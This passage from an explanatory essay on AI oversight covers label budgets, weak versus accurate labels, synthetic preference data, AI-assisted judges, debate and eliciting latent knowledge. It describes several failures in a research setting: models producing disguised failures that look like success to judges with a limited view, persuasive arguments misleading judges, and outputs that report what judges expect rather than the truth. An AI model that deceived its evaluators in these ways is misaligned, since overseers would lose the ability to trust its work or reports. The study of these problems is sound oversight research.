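The counterfactual agent in the physician example asks for the physician's intention at every visit. Zhang and Bareinboim also describe a hybrid agent, which may ask at no more than a fraction δ of visits. At each visit, it decides whether to ask and then chooses a treatment. If it doesn't ask, the treatment cannot depend on what the physician would have said. This restriction makes the optimization harder than in an ordinary Markov decision process, but general methods for polynomial equations can solve it.

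In the simulation, more advice led to more reward:

| Limit on asking | Cumulative reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12,162 | 0% |
| 10% of the time | 13,023 | 11% |
| 50% | 15,580 | 46% |
| 90% | 18,736 | 88% |
| Always | 19,650 | 100% |

The gain is nearly proportional to the amount of advice because advice raises the chance of health by 0.30 at every visit, whether the patient's hormone level is low or high. It therefore hardly matters which visits the agent chooses for advice. Treatment also affects the hormone level at the next visit, but this barely changes the total.

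In many real tasks, advice would be much more useful in some cases than in others. Suppose it raised the chance of health by 0.50 at one visit in ten and by only 0.05 at the rest. An agent that could recognise the important visits and asked only then would get 53% of the possible gain by asking at 10% of visits. Raising the limit to 50% of visits would increase that share to only 74%. If the agent could not recognise the important visits, it would have to ask at random, and the gain would again be proportional to the number of visits at which it asked.

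Advice about a lasting condition would also have diminishing returns, because later intentions would add little once the physician's first few had made a diagnosis nearly certain. The agent should therefore ask early.

### More judgements or better-informed ones

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much better one behaviour is than another. A label from a judge with a limited view costs 1 unit and is 0.3 points too high on average. A label from a judge who sees everything costs 10 units and has no bias. Both kinds of label have a variance of 1, and apart from the bias, different judges' errors are independent.

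The mean squared error of an average is the square of its bias plus its variance. With a budget of B, the developer can buy B cheap labels or B/10 full-view labels, so the errors are

cheap labels: 0.3² + 1/B = 0.09 + 1/B

full-view labels: 10/B

| Budget | Error with cheap labels | Error with full-view labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.110 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

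At a budget of 100, full-view labels and cheap labels give the same error. Below that, cheap labels do better because there are too few full-view labels to average out their noise. Above it, full-view labels do better because cheap labels can't bring the error below 0.09, no matter how many are used.

In general, the two kinds of label are equally accurate when the budget equals the variance times the difference in price, divided by the square of the bias. If the bias were 0.15 instead of 0.3, full-view labels would be the better choice only with a budget above 400. In the CUDA example, a judge with 50% suspicion thinks a hidden failure is 2 points better than a visible one, when it is 1 point worse. With this bias of 3 points, a single full-view label would be more accurate than ten cheap ones.

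The developer cannot calculate this without knowing the bias, and cannot estimate the bias from cheap labels alone. A sensible first step is to have both kinds of judge label the same few cases. If the bias is similar across many cases, the developer can subtract it from the cheap labels. This correction does not work for hidden failures, which affect only the cases in which something went wrong.

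### Combining accurate and inaccurate labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested a similar choice by training language models to classify text. They set the price of an accurate label at $1 and that of a weak label at 10 cents. The weak labels came from a small language model. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on weak labels and then on accurate ones, and looked for the best combination at each budget:

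| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, and buying only accurate ones worked best on a large budget. In between, a mix worked better than either alone. At $257, nine in ten labels were weak, but they accounted for only about half of the spending. The larger model learned roughly what the task was from weak labels, and when additional weak labels stopped helping, accurate ones improved it further.

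The weak labels were wrong because a small model made mistakes, not because information was hidden from it. A larger model can sometimes ignore such mistakes if they follow no simple pattern. Judges who all miss the same hidden failure make a consistent mistake, which a model can easily learn, so their weak labels would probably be less useful than these results suggest.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference data with data that language models had both written and judged. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on a 2022 dataset, and that a synthetic one costs 1 to 2 cents. They then trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data.

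At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at making responses more helpful, and most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. Human data didn't catch up until $13,000, and then only for two of the three models. It never caught up on summaries. A small amount of human data made one model worse. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on $300 worth of comparisons, and 52% after $13,000 worth.

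The result depends on the price of a comparison. At 10 cents each, the lowest figure in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the 10,000 human comparisons would have cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. Synthetic data would still have been the better choice for a few hundred dollars, but the gap would have been much smaller.

Banerjee and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of data in a single training run usually did worse than using the better one alone. This seems to contradict Mallen and Belrose, but they trained on the weak labels first and the accurate ones afterwards. The human data may also not have been more accurate than the other kind. One widely used source was much worse than another, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded preferences are not real opinions.

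Another language model judged all the responses in this experiment. It agreed with two of the researchers on 66% to 78% of comparisons, about as often as the two agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for a person reading the same text. But it could not detect anything that such a person would miss. The experiment therefore shows how cheaply developers can make responses look better to a reader, but not that synthetic data would help with hidden failures.

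### Giving judges an AI assistant

An AI assistant might help judges notice more without doing all the reading themselves, and it could be worth paying for even if it is quite imperfect. Suppose assistance raised the cost of a cheap label from 1 unit to 2 and reduced its bias from 0.3 to 0.1. The error would then be 0.01 + 2/B, which is lower than that of either other kind of label when the budget B is between 12.5 and 800.

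Researchers often test assistance by asking judges with less knowledge or information than an expert to supervise a capable model. In a debate, two AI systems try to persuade the judge of different answers. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments from 2024 in which more persuasive debaters led such judges to better decisions. In the experiment on misleading arguments, by contrast, a single model that became more persuasive led judges to accept more wrong answers. Debate may have worked better because a debater gains by exposing its opponent's mistakes. This can work only if the debater can find the mistake and show it to the judge, for example by quoting the error message that its opponent left out.

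An assistant can also tell judges what to look for. In a study with 12 participants, Merker and colleagues sometimes named the feature that the robot was unsure about, such as its distance from people, before showing the comparisons. With this explanation, the robot learned a better reward function from ten answers, and the benefit was larger when it also used the improved method for choosing questions. Participants found the explained questions easier but did not clearly prefer them overall.

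The explanations left one participant unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. All the judges could also see the feature once they looked for it. Directing their attention to it would not have helped if it had been hidden behind the robot hand.

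If the assistant was itself trained on the approval of judges with a limited view, it may have learned to reassure them, and its advice could then increase the bias in the labels. Developers could check for this by comparing assisted labels with a few labels from judges who had the full view.

### Eliciting what the model knows

Another option is to get the information from the model. A model that controls a robot hand probably needs to represent where the ball is, even if the judges cannot see it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

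For the robot hand, developers might train an extra output to indicate whether the hand is holding the ball. They would train it on attempts that people can check from several angles, then rely on it for attempts that people cannot check. If the output reflected what the program represents about the ball, the developers could reward real grasps instead of apparent ones.

However, the output could instead learn to predict what the judges would say. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that depends only on a program's behaviour can guarantee that this won't happen. Their theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal activations, but that doesn't show that those methods work.

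Mallen and Belrose describe research from 2023 in which large models trained on a weaker model's labels often became more accurate than the labels. In their own tests, larger models needed fewer examples. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on only ten questions. This suggests that a small amount of feedback can be enough to bring out knowledge a model already has. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because they knew the answers, so the results do not show that a model will answer honestly when nobody can check.

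The choice of cases to check may therefore matter more than their number. If one attempt in 100 is a disguised failure, a random sample of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none. Labels for a sample with no disguised failures could not distinguish an output that reports the ball's position from one that predicts the judges' impressions. Developers could instead stage ten disguised failures in front of a second camera, for a tenth of the labelling cost. An output that still indicated that the hand was holding the ball would fail. An output that passed might still be wrong about a kind of disguise that nobody had thought to stage.
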